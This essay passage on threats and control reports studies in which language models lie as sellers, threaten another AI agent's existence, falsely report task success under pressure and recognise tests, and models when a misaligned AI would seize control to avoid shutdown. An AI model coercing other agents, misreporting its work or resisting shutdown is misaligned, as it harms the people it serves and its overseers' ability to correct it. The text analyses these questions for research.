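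A penalty can limit the damage an agent does even when it doesn't change the agent's conduct. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) simulates a market in which dishonest sellers lose reputation when buyers complain. Honest sellers also attract some mistaken complaints, so the rules forgive a few complaints. A perfectly rational seller could therefore lie a little without losing reputation.

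A language model instructed to cheat as a seller could not judge how much lying it would get away with. It lied far too often, and its reputation collapsed under a rule that penalised every excess complaint. Harm under that rule was between 0.24 and 0.35 on the study's scale. It was between 0.52 and 0.71 under a rule that acted only when complaints crossed a threshold, because the seller could keep making sales between penalties. Even under the stricter rule, harm was much higher than the 0.023 expected from a perfectly rational cheat. The reputation penalty seems to have reduced harm more by driving customers away than by deterring the model.

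### Varying the motive and the victim

No published experiment seems to have varied both a model's motive and the victim of a threat, so the table of four agents in the first section remains untested on language models.

Meincke and colleagues varied who was threatened, a puppy in one prompt and the model in others, but they measured correct answers rather than willingness to comply, and did not assign the models different motives. *Beyond Vibe Decision Theory* comes closer to varying motives, because it places models in cooperative or competitive situations and then tries to influence them. Encouragement to cooperate shifted the rate of cooperation by up to 34 per cent in competitive situations, while pressure to compete shifted it by no more than 2 per cent in cooperative ones. But the study included no threats, and placing a model in a competitive situation does not necessarily make it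 selfish.

In a fuller experiment, researchers could tell the same model, in separate runs, to care about its own score, its team's score or everyone's, or to refuse a particular act whatever the consequences. They could then make the same demand each time while threatening the model, its teammates or strangers. If the model followed its instructions, it would give in to threats against teammates but not strangers when told to care about its team's score. This would show whether the model could act out an assigned motive, but not what motive it had without the instructions.

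### Threats between models

Language models can also threaten one another. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study by the strategy professor Kenneth Payne, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. Their threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. King's College London's *Shall we play a game* reports that when one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but across 21 games they never chose any of the eight options for conceding, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender.

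Conflict also accelerated when both sides found each other's threats credible. A lack of assurance could explain this, since a player that expects an attack whatever it does has a reason to strike first. The models may have reasoned this way, or they may have copied leaders in thrillers and books on strategy. GPT-5.2 sometimes struck only military targets and avoided population centres, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*. That resembles Kavka's Scrupulous Retaliation, but a leader might choose the same targets just to limit the enemy's response.

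Threats seem to have had little influence on the reasons models gave in a study by Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*. In most refusals, the models mentioned the threat and called it irrelevant, and they never cited it as a reason for approval.

The Manager Coercion Bench, a benchmark from July 2026, tests whether models make threats without being asked. The model works at a fictional analytics company and needs another AI agent, Atlas, to do a small office task such as tidying a data file. Atlas always declines politely. The model can then write to Atlas again, report that the task is finished, or report failure. It labels each message to Atlas on a nine-step scale of pressure. The top two steps are threats to Atlas's standing or existence. Each model had 30 conversations in each version of the test.

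In the basic version, the model was Atlas's colleague and had no stated authority over it. Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 did no more than reword the request, except for one threat in 60 conversations when the developers repeated the test.

Models made threats more often when they had authority. When the developers hid the scale and used another model to judge the messages, the four models that made threats did so in 109 of 240 conversations as colleagues and 166 of 240 as managers. Gemini and DeepSeek kept threatening Atlas even when it had a real scheduling conflict. Grok and Gemini were no gentler when Atlas was a copy of themselves, which is evidence against the idea that these two models favor their own kind. But an explicit instruction not to coerce Atlas eliminated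 the threats in every model.

In the benchmark, the model being tested is also threatened with losing the client's account if the task isn't done. In a version with no way to report failure, Gemini falsely claimed success in about two thirds of its conversations, compared with 5 of 30 without the threat. Grok lied about equally often with or without the threat. Gemini responded as one might expect of a worker whose boss demands something impossible and can't easily check whether it has been done.

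The developers caution that they designed the situations to bring out coercion, so the results don't show how often models threaten each other in ordinary use. They also caution that models may recognise that they are being tested. DeepSeek, the only model whose written reasoning they could read in full, recognised the test in 10 of 30 conversations as a manager. It tended to make threats in those conversations, so the developers can't rule out that recognising the test encourages coercion. As a colleague, it recognised the test in only 4 of 30 conversations but threatened Atlas almost as much. The benchmark doesn't show whether a model would carry out its threats or, because Atlas never gives in, whether those threats would work.

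### Surrogate goals

People can't easily choose what they care about, but the designer of an AI agent has some control over how it responds to threats. In 2017, Tobias Baumann proposed that designers give an agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to draw threats away from what its principal (the person it acts for) cares about and towards something harmless.

Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent make decisions for his business. A competitor, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob unless he leaves the local market. Bob can instruct his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. She is just as likely to get what she wants, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

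Suppose each advertising campaign would cost Bob $2,000, and his agent gives in to 40 per cent of such threats. Without a surrogate goal, ten threats lead to six campaigns and $12,000 of damage. With a surrogate goal, Alice still gets her way four times and wastes $600 on the other six, but Bob avoids the $12,000 of damage. This leaves Bob better off without making Alice worse off. A policy of refusing threats would also protect Bob if Alice believed in it, but she would lose the four concessions, and Bob would have to judge when refusing was wise.

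The arrangement depends on Alice believing that the agent cares about burned money. If she suspects it will ignore the surrogate threat, she will threaten the advertisements as before. Even if she believes the agent has the surrogate goal, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat when both work equally well. To give her one, Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but this might lead to more harm if Alice ignored the surrogate goal.

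The two threats must also cost Alice the same in total. If the advertisements would expose her to a lawsuit, burning $100 would be cheaper, and she might make more threats. A surrogate goal doesn't help against someone who enjoys hurting Bob, because burning money wouldn't give them that pleasure.

### Testing surrogate goals

Oesterheld and colleagues built 101 scenarios to test whether models would treat ordinary and surrogate threats alike. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, it threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the sum that spreading the rumours would have cost. A third version of each scenario contained a pointless threat. The researchers sampled each model's answer 20 times per scenario to estimate how often the model gave in.

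Some models ordinarily never gave in to threats, which would have made the two responses match trivially, so the researchers wrote prompts that produced a mixture of yielding and refusing. They also told the models not to give in to pointless threats. The rates of yielding in the experiment are therefore weak evidence of how the models would behave without those instructions.

The researchers compared four methods:

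- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, taught the model to answer surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones.
- A three-step method asked the model to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat and respond to the translation.
- A variant of the three-step method used a model with extra training in translation.

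The three-step method gives the model each step separately. When the model decides whether David should pay, it is shown only the threat to spread rumours. If it were shown that the company was really threatening to burn money, it might decide against paying because burning money wouldn't harm David, and the surrogate goal would fail.

| Method | Match between responses to surrogate and ordinary threats | Approximate change in behaviour when money might burn but nobody has made a threat |
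|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | much the worst | just over 5 percentage points with written reasoning, over 10 without |
| Fine-tuning | best | about 9 points |
| Three steps | close second | at most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The last column measures whether the surrogate goal changes the agent's behavior in situations that don't involve threats. For example, an agent with this goal should not start campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. The researchers checked this with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats. They also tested general knowledge, mathematics, programming and truthfulness. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these scores, while the simple prompt reduced some of them. Claude 3 Opus scored much lower with the simple prompt, mainly because it refused more questions, but GPT-4's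 scores did not drop as much.

Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall because it matched the responses almost as well as fine-tuning and interfered least with everything else. It didn't work reliably on every model. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the researchers got results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The models were old when the paper appeared in April 2026. The researchers had done all their fine-tuning two years earlier, on GPT-3.5. Newer models may follow a simple prompt better, or be more likely to notice that a surrogate threat is harmless and refuse it.

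The experiment tested only the target's side of the arrangement. The threats came from written scenarios, so no threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal or whether to switch to the harmless threat. The agents could only give in or refuse. A real target might answer hostile advertisements with advertisements of its own, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

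## Means of control that suit each motive

The designer of an AI agent may be able to choose what it cares about, but governments and employers have to deal with people as they are. When threats don't work, they can offer the person rewards, make the act impossible or pointless, argue, treat the person fairly, acknowledge what the person holds sacred, or condemn the act by law. The table shows how each method might influence the four types of agent. The entries follow from the definitions of the types, but real people mix the motives.

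| Means | Self-interested | Group-motivated | Impartial altruist | Constraint-keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | money or freedom for itself | benefits for the group | benefits for anyone | works unless the demand breaks a constraint |
| Denial | works | works | works | works |
| Argument | the act won't pay | the act will hurt the group | the act will do more harm than good | the constraint does or doesn't apply here |
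| Fair procedure | helps if it makes punishment more accurate | helps if the group is treated fairly | helps if obeying fair institutions does good | can create a duty to obey |
| Symbolic recognition | little effect | helps if it honours the group | helps if it reduces conflict | helps if complying had seemed like a betrayal |
| Legal condemnation | matters only for reputation | depends on whether the group agrees | is evidence that the act does harm | can strengthen an existing constraint |

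### Reward and denial

Becker's model of crime concentrates on making offences less attractive. Dugan and Chenoweth (2012), in *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, add the value of abstaining. In a simplified version of their model, a person abstains when

x + t × G > y − p × F

Here x is the value of his present situation, G is a reward for abstaining and t is the chance that he receives it. His gain from the offence is y, p is the chance of punishment and F is its severity.

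Suppose an attack is worth 60 to a militant, his present situation is worth 20, and he faces a 40 per cent chance of a punishment he rates at 50. Attacking is then worth 40, so he attacks. If he is offered a reward of 50 for abstaining and thinks he has a 50 per cent chance of getting it, abstaining is worth 45, and he stays at home. Without the reward, the punishment would have to more than double to stop him.

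A government that has broken its promises will have a low t, so even a generous offer may achieve little. Rewards can also encourage extortion, as ransoms can. Spain and Italy reduced this problem by asking for something in return. Spain pardoned imprisoned members of the Basque group ETA who publicly renounced it, and Italy was lenient with members of the Red Brigades whose information led to other arrests.

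Denial works whatever the agent's motive. If the bank in the earlier example fits a time lock to its vault, the clerk can't open it at night, however much the thieves offer or threaten. The lock also protects the clerk, because the thieves have less reason to approach him. But people who can't commit one offence may commit another. Dugan and Chenoweth cite a study that found metal detectors reduced airline hijackings, but other hostage-taking later increased.

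Strong defences may also prolong a conflict. Lieberman (2025), in *Why Deterrence Failed on October 7, 2023?*, argues that combining them with repeated retaliation, meant to build deterrence over time, can lead to an "attrition trap" that favours the weaker side. This could happen if Israel stops enough attacks to tolerate the rest, while Hamas can present surviving each round as a victory.

### Argument, fairness and condemnation

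Someone who acts on principle may change her mind if she learns she has the facts wrong. Suppose an altruist plans to break into a laboratory because she believes it experiments on monkeys. The threat of prison might not deter her, but proof that the experiments ended last year would leave her with no reason to break in. A pacifist who won't work at a factory because she thinks it makes artillery shells may accept the job if she learns that it makes tractors. This works only if she trusts the person telling her and the disagreement is about facts.

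Some governments use religious dialogue to try to persuade convicted terrorists that their beliefs don't justify violence. These programmes also train detainees' wives for work and pay for their children's education. Dugan and Chenoweth note that some of these efforts look promising, but combining dialogue with family support makes it hard to tell how much the dialogue contributes.

An authority has legitimacy when people believe it has the right to decide. A woman who loses a court case may obey a ruling she thinks is wrong because the judge listened to her and applied the same rules to both sides. Her respect for the court lowers C, which is how bad complying is for her. That respect probably won't persuade her to do something she regards as murder. A self-interested agent doesn't care about fairness as such, but he has more to gain by obeying the law when trials are fair, because fair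 trials are less likely to convict the innocent.

Symbolic recognition can also lower C. In the earlier studies of hypothetical peace deals, concessions such as an apology reduced opposition among people who had reacted angrily to offers of money. An apology costs little money, but those who would have to make it may consider their own version of events sacred.

Law can also influence people by expressing society's disapproval. In *Battle for our Souls*, Arlen and Kornhauser apply this idea to corporate crime and reject the assumption that employees act only from self-interest, after weighing every advantage and disadvantage. Psychological research suggests that employees also want to think of themselves as good people, and that they make most ethical decisions quickly and intuitively. Some legal scholars have concluded that condemnation could replace much of the punishment for corporate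 crime.

Arlen and Kornhauser disagree, because self-interest tends to dominate intuitive decisions. Conscience can override it if the employee is thinking about the law at that moment and would feel guilt or shame at breaking it. A salesman at dinner, for example, may have a few seconds to decide whether to bribe an official. If his colleagues pay bribes and nobody goes to jail, he may not think of the law. Arlen and Kornhauser therefore argue that condemnation deters only if individual offenders face a substantial risk of conviction. They would also make companies liable for all their employees' misconduct and take away the profit companies expect from it, so that employers have a reason to keep employees thinking about the law.

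This approach suits people with ordinary consciences. A militant who despises the government may treat its condemnation as an honour.

### Conciliation in Israel

Dugan and Chenoweth tested whether rewarding peaceful conduct reduces terrorism. They used software to search 243,448 Reuters articles for Israeli actions towards Palestinians and other non-state groups between June 1987 and December 2004. Research assistants checked the results and corrected errors in about 30 per cent of them, leaving 6,070 actions. The researchers rated each action on a seven-point scale from full concessions to deadly repression. They then compared the actions directed at Palestinians with 1,208 attacks on Israeli targets, including some by unknown attackers.

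Their statistical model covered 191 months and predicted the number of attacks in each month from Israel's actions the month before, allowing for attacks in the previous four months. Attack records for 1993, the year of the first Oslo agreement between Israel and the Palestinians, are missing because the company that collected them lost the boxes.

| Monthly averages | First Intifada (1987–93) | Oslo period (1993–2000) | Second Intifada (2000–04) |
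|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 7.7 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Conciliatory actions | 4.0 | 10.2 | 8.1 |
| Repressive actions | 14.4 | 12.9 | 29.9 |
| Attacks after conciliatory actions | rose after a few, then fell as they increased | rose after a few, then fell as they increased | fell |
| Attacks after repressive actions | no significant change | no significant change | rose |

During the second intifada, each additional conciliatory action was associated with about 5 per cent fewer attacks the next month, and each repressive action with about 2 per cent more. Conciliatory actions that benefited the general population, such as lifting a curfew, were associated with fewer attacks, while those aimed at suspected militants, such as releasing prisoners, had no significant effect. Dugan and Chenoweth attribute this pattern to militants' dependence on their community for recruits and money. The pattern is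 also consistent with group-motivated militants.

Over the whole period, predicted attacks rose with the number of conciliatory actions Israel took in a month, up to about eight, and then fell. Dugan and Chenoweth suggest that a few gestures might have seemed insincere or encouraged militants to demand more. According to the published coefficients, Israel had to take about sixteen conciliatory actions in a month, twice its monthly average, before the predicted number of attacks fell below the number after a month with none.

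The monthly count also gives a minister's optimistic remark the same weight as a signed peace accord, so the results don't show whether material benefits or friendly words mattered more. Israel may also have been more conciliatory when it expected violence to decline, and controlling for earlier attacks can't fully rule this out.

Other researchers have reached different conclusions. Alimi and Maney (2022), in *Rethinking Moving beyond Deterrence*, studied the first intifada using mainly declassified Israeli security records and found no evidence that conciliation had an effect. They argue that governments publicise concessions and hide repression, which would distort a count based on news reports. Bejan and Parkin (2015), in *Examining the Effect of Repressive and Conciliatory Government Actions on Terrorism Activity*, used another statistical method and found that repression reduced attacks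 while conciliation had no effect.

Hsu and McDowall say the wider question of whether government action reduces terrorism is open, and that answers vary by method. *Political Process, State Actions, and Variations in Insurgent Violence* (2025) argues that the effects of both policies depend on the political circumstances in which a state uses them. The Israeli evidence makes it reasonable to try sustained conciliation, but not to rely on it. Dugan and Chenoweth don't recommend conciliation alone, and they couldn't have tested it, because Israel took at least one repressive action in every month they studied.

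### When the controller doesn't know the motive

A government can rarely tell which of its opponents are self-interested and which are acting on principle. Suppose a new penalty cuts offending by 40 percentage points among self-interested people and raises it by 20 points among principled opponents of the law. If s is the share of self-interested people, the penalty reduces offending overall when

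40 × s > 20 × (1 − s)

The penalty reduces the total number of offenders when more than one third of the population is self-interested. In a population of 1,000 with 600 self-interested people, it leads to 240 fewer offenders among them and 80 more among the other 400, a net fall of 160. With only 200 self-interested people, it leads to a net rise of 80.

The break-even share also depends on how much harm each group does. If a principled opponent's offence does three times as much harm as a self-interested person's, the penalty reduces total harm only when more than 60 per cent of people are self-interested.

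Denial is useful here because it doesn't require knowing anyone's motives. Suppose better locks would cut offending by 15 points in both groups. The penalty would reduce offending more than the locks only if more than 58 per cent of people are self-interested. A government that thinks the share is equally likely to be 20 or 80 per cent should choose the locks, since the penalty would reduce offending by an average of only 10 points.

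The government could do better still by trying the penalty in one district first. If the trial shows that the share is 80 per cent, the penalty reduces offending by 28 points. If the share is 20 per cent, the government can use the locks instead and reduce offending by 15 points. The average reduction is 21.5 points, so the trial is worthwhile if it costs less than the value of a further 6.5-point reduction.

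Past conduct can also reveal motives, as the German church-tax studies showed, but people have a reason to fake them. If a country excuses conscientious objectors from a year in the army, men who simply dislike the army will claim to have moral objections. The country can discourage them by making objectors work in a hospital for two years instead. A man who would rather spend one year in the army than two in a hospital then has no reason to lie. But sincere objectors also have to serve the extra year.

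### Agents nobody can coerce

If an official never yields to threats, gangsters can't coerce her, but neither can the courts. This is the central trade-off in choosing which motives to encourage in people who hold power.

Such officials are clearly valuable when the threats come from criminals or a tyrant. A judge who can't be intimidated can convict a gang leader. A dictator needs soldiers he can threaten into firing on a crowd, and can't use those who refuse. If everyone knows that an official won't yield, fewer people will threaten her.

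The argument against principled agents is that their principles may be wrong. A nurse might sincerely believe that a vaccine is poisonous and secretly inject patients with salt water instead. A self-interested nurse selling the vaccine on the side would probably stop if she thought the hospital would catch her. The sincere nurse may keep going because she believes she is saving lives, and she will see any punishment as something she has to endure to save them.

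An altruist with mistaken beliefs may take drastic action to prevent an imaginary disaster, while a constraint-keeping agent with a mistaken rule often just refuses to do something that someone else can do instead. If a registrar refuses to marry divorced people, the couple can go to a colleague, unless every registrar has the same objection.

Suppose that criminals threaten 30 out of every 1,000 officials, and that courts need to overrule 10 others who hold mistaken principles. If giving in to a criminal does as much harm as defying the courts, officials who never yield are the better choice, because they fail in 10 cases rather than 30. Officials who yield are better if each act of defiance does more than three times as much harm as each surrender. If the courts served a dictator, there would be more reason to want officials who refuse.

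A judge can reduce the conflict by refusing to give in to threats but accepting correction through a fair procedure. When an appeal court overrules her, she complies because she thinks it has the right to decide. But someone who takes over the appeal court, or convincingly forges its orders, can control her.

The authority can also remove an official it can't persuade. This works much better if she refuses openly. A hospital can replace a nurse who says she won't give the vaccine, but it may not discover for months that another nurse has been giving salt water instead.

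### Which AI systems would bargain

Researchers call an AI system misaligned when its goals conflict with what its designers want. Suppose one such system wants paperclips, and will get 10 if it cooperates with people, 100 if it successfully turns against them and none if it tries and fails. It will get more paperclips on average by turning against them if its chance of success is above 10 per cent.

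People could raise that threshold to 40 per cent either by increasing the reward for cooperating to 40 paperclips or by threatening to punish a failed attempt with something as bad as losing 50 paperclips. The threshold also depends on the system's goal. If its satisfaction rises only with the square root of the number of paperclips, the threshold is about 32 per cent without any extra reward or punishment, because a modest but certain gain is worth more to it.

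Bargaining is easiest with an AI that wants something people can supply and values each extra unit less than the last. But an AI that valued stealing for its own sake would gain nothing from being allowed to buy the things it would otherwise steal.

Some people argue that AI systems should have legal rights for this reason. An AI of roughly human ability that could own property and trade would have more to lose by stealing or using violence, since people could shut it down. Critics reply that it would still commit any crime it expected to profit from and get away with. For instance, it might release a disease if the people managing one of its contracts were costing it money. If people paid it not to do this, it could demand more later.

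Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks how people could restrain an AI far more capable than themselves that gave no weight to their welfare. His example is a superintelligence that needs zinc to make paperclips. He considers four situations, with people in a weaker position each time:

- If people can punish theft, and punishing it costs them less than putting up with it, the superintelligence buys the zinc.
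- If they can't punish it but can move to the territory of a rival superintelligence, it takes only part of their zinc so that they stay.
- If they can't leave either, it taxes them moderately so that they keep producing, as a sensible autocrat would.
- If it has no long-term interest in them, they can produce only enough to survive. It then has little to steal and may have to pay in advance for more.

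The last idea comes from the economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. In the terms used earlier, people hold their own future output hostage.

In the second and third situations, the result depends on patience. Let S be what the superintelligence gets by seizing everything now, s what it gets in each later period after doing so, and T what it gets in each period by taking a moderate share. If it values each period at δ times the one before, it takes the moderate share when

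δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, δ must be at least two thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He warns that designing AI systems to care only about the near future, which some researchers consider safer, could make a powerful system more destructive.

Thompson's conclusion depends heavily on people remaining useful. If the superintelligence could replace them with machines that earned it 50 in every later period, seizing everything would yield more than taxation in every period, no matter how patient it was. Thompson argues that it might still leave zinc production to people and use its own computing power for harder work. But this would be true only if people cost it less than simple machines would.

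*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about patience. In its model, an AI earns a reward of 1 in each period until people shut it down, and can remove that risk by taking control. If there is a 1 per cent chance of shutdown each period, and the AI values each period at 99 per cent of the one before, cooperating is worth about 50 and taking control is worth 99 minus whatever the AI loses by doing so. It takes control if that loss is less than about 49. A less patient AI, which values each period at 90 per cent of the one before, wouldn't take control even if it lost nothing by doing so.

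The models differ because Thompson's superintelligence has already won and may want people to keep working, while Saklakov's AI is still under human control and loses nothing if humans don't cooperate. Saklakov's model also assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a takeover had only an even chance of success, and failure meant shutdown, it would be worth 49.5 to the AI before costs, slightly less than cooperating.

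People could also make Saklakov's AI less likely to rebel by promising to shut it down less often. If the chance of shutdown fell to 0.1 per cent, the AI would take control only if doing so cost less than about 8. But such a promise would make it harder to stop the AI when it made a mistake.

### Deterring and punishing AI systems

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that deterrence might make no sense against a powerful AI outside human control. They think such an AI is unlikely to share the incentives that make people respond to threats. Once it could copy itself and secure its own computing power, sanctions, legal penalties and even military force might not affect it.

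Generous and colleagues assert this in a single paragraph, without a model or data. An AI that wants to preserve itself does have something to lose, so the stronger part of their argument is that people may be unable to reach it. Destroying one data centre is a small threat to an AI with copies in a hundred others, though it could be a serious threat to an AI that needed that particular one. Their recommendations are mainly forms of denial: monitoring, better secrecy about how people detect misbehaving AI, and teams ready to respond if one escapes.

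The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects to punishing AI systems even if it would work, partly on moral grounds. People may be creating beings whose welfare matters, then controlling both their motives and their choices. Threatening them as well would be especially disturbing if they had no fair way to leave. He thinks any punishment should at least meet the standards people apply to one another, such as being humane and proportionate, and he doubts those standards are high enough.

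He also thinks punishment would be dangerous. He thinks conflicts in which powerful agents carry out threats against each other are among the worst ways the future could go, and he doesn't want people to start them. An AI might also have a policy of refusing to give in to threats, just as people refuse to negotiate with terrorists.

Human law relies on threats too, and few people want to abolish it. But in the paperclip example, a larger reward raised the threshold as much as a punishment did, so people may not need to threaten an AI that is willing to trade. They could also shut down a dangerous system to prevent harm, without making it suffer as a warning to others.

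### Refusing openly and accepting correction

The trade-off between resisting coercion and accepting control is more severe for AI systems than for officials, because a company can run thousands of copies of one model. If the model has a mistaken principle, every copy has it too, and there is no colleague without it to turn to instead.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, addresses this problem. It allows a model to raise objections, suggest alternatives and decline to take part in something it considers wrong, as a conscientious objector would. But the model should not deceive the people overseeing it, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist shutdown and retraining. A few absolute constraints, such as never helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, apply whatever anyone offers or argues.

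Under these principles, Anthropic can correct a model whose values are mistaken without having to threaten it. But the model would also accept correction when its values were right and the company's were wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that resistance could sometimes be ethical, but accepts this drawback because nobody can yet reliably check whether a model's values are good enough to trust.

Under the constitution, a stolen model should stop helping but still not resist retraining. A thief who couldn't threaten or bribe the model into helping might therefore be able to retrain it until it was willing.
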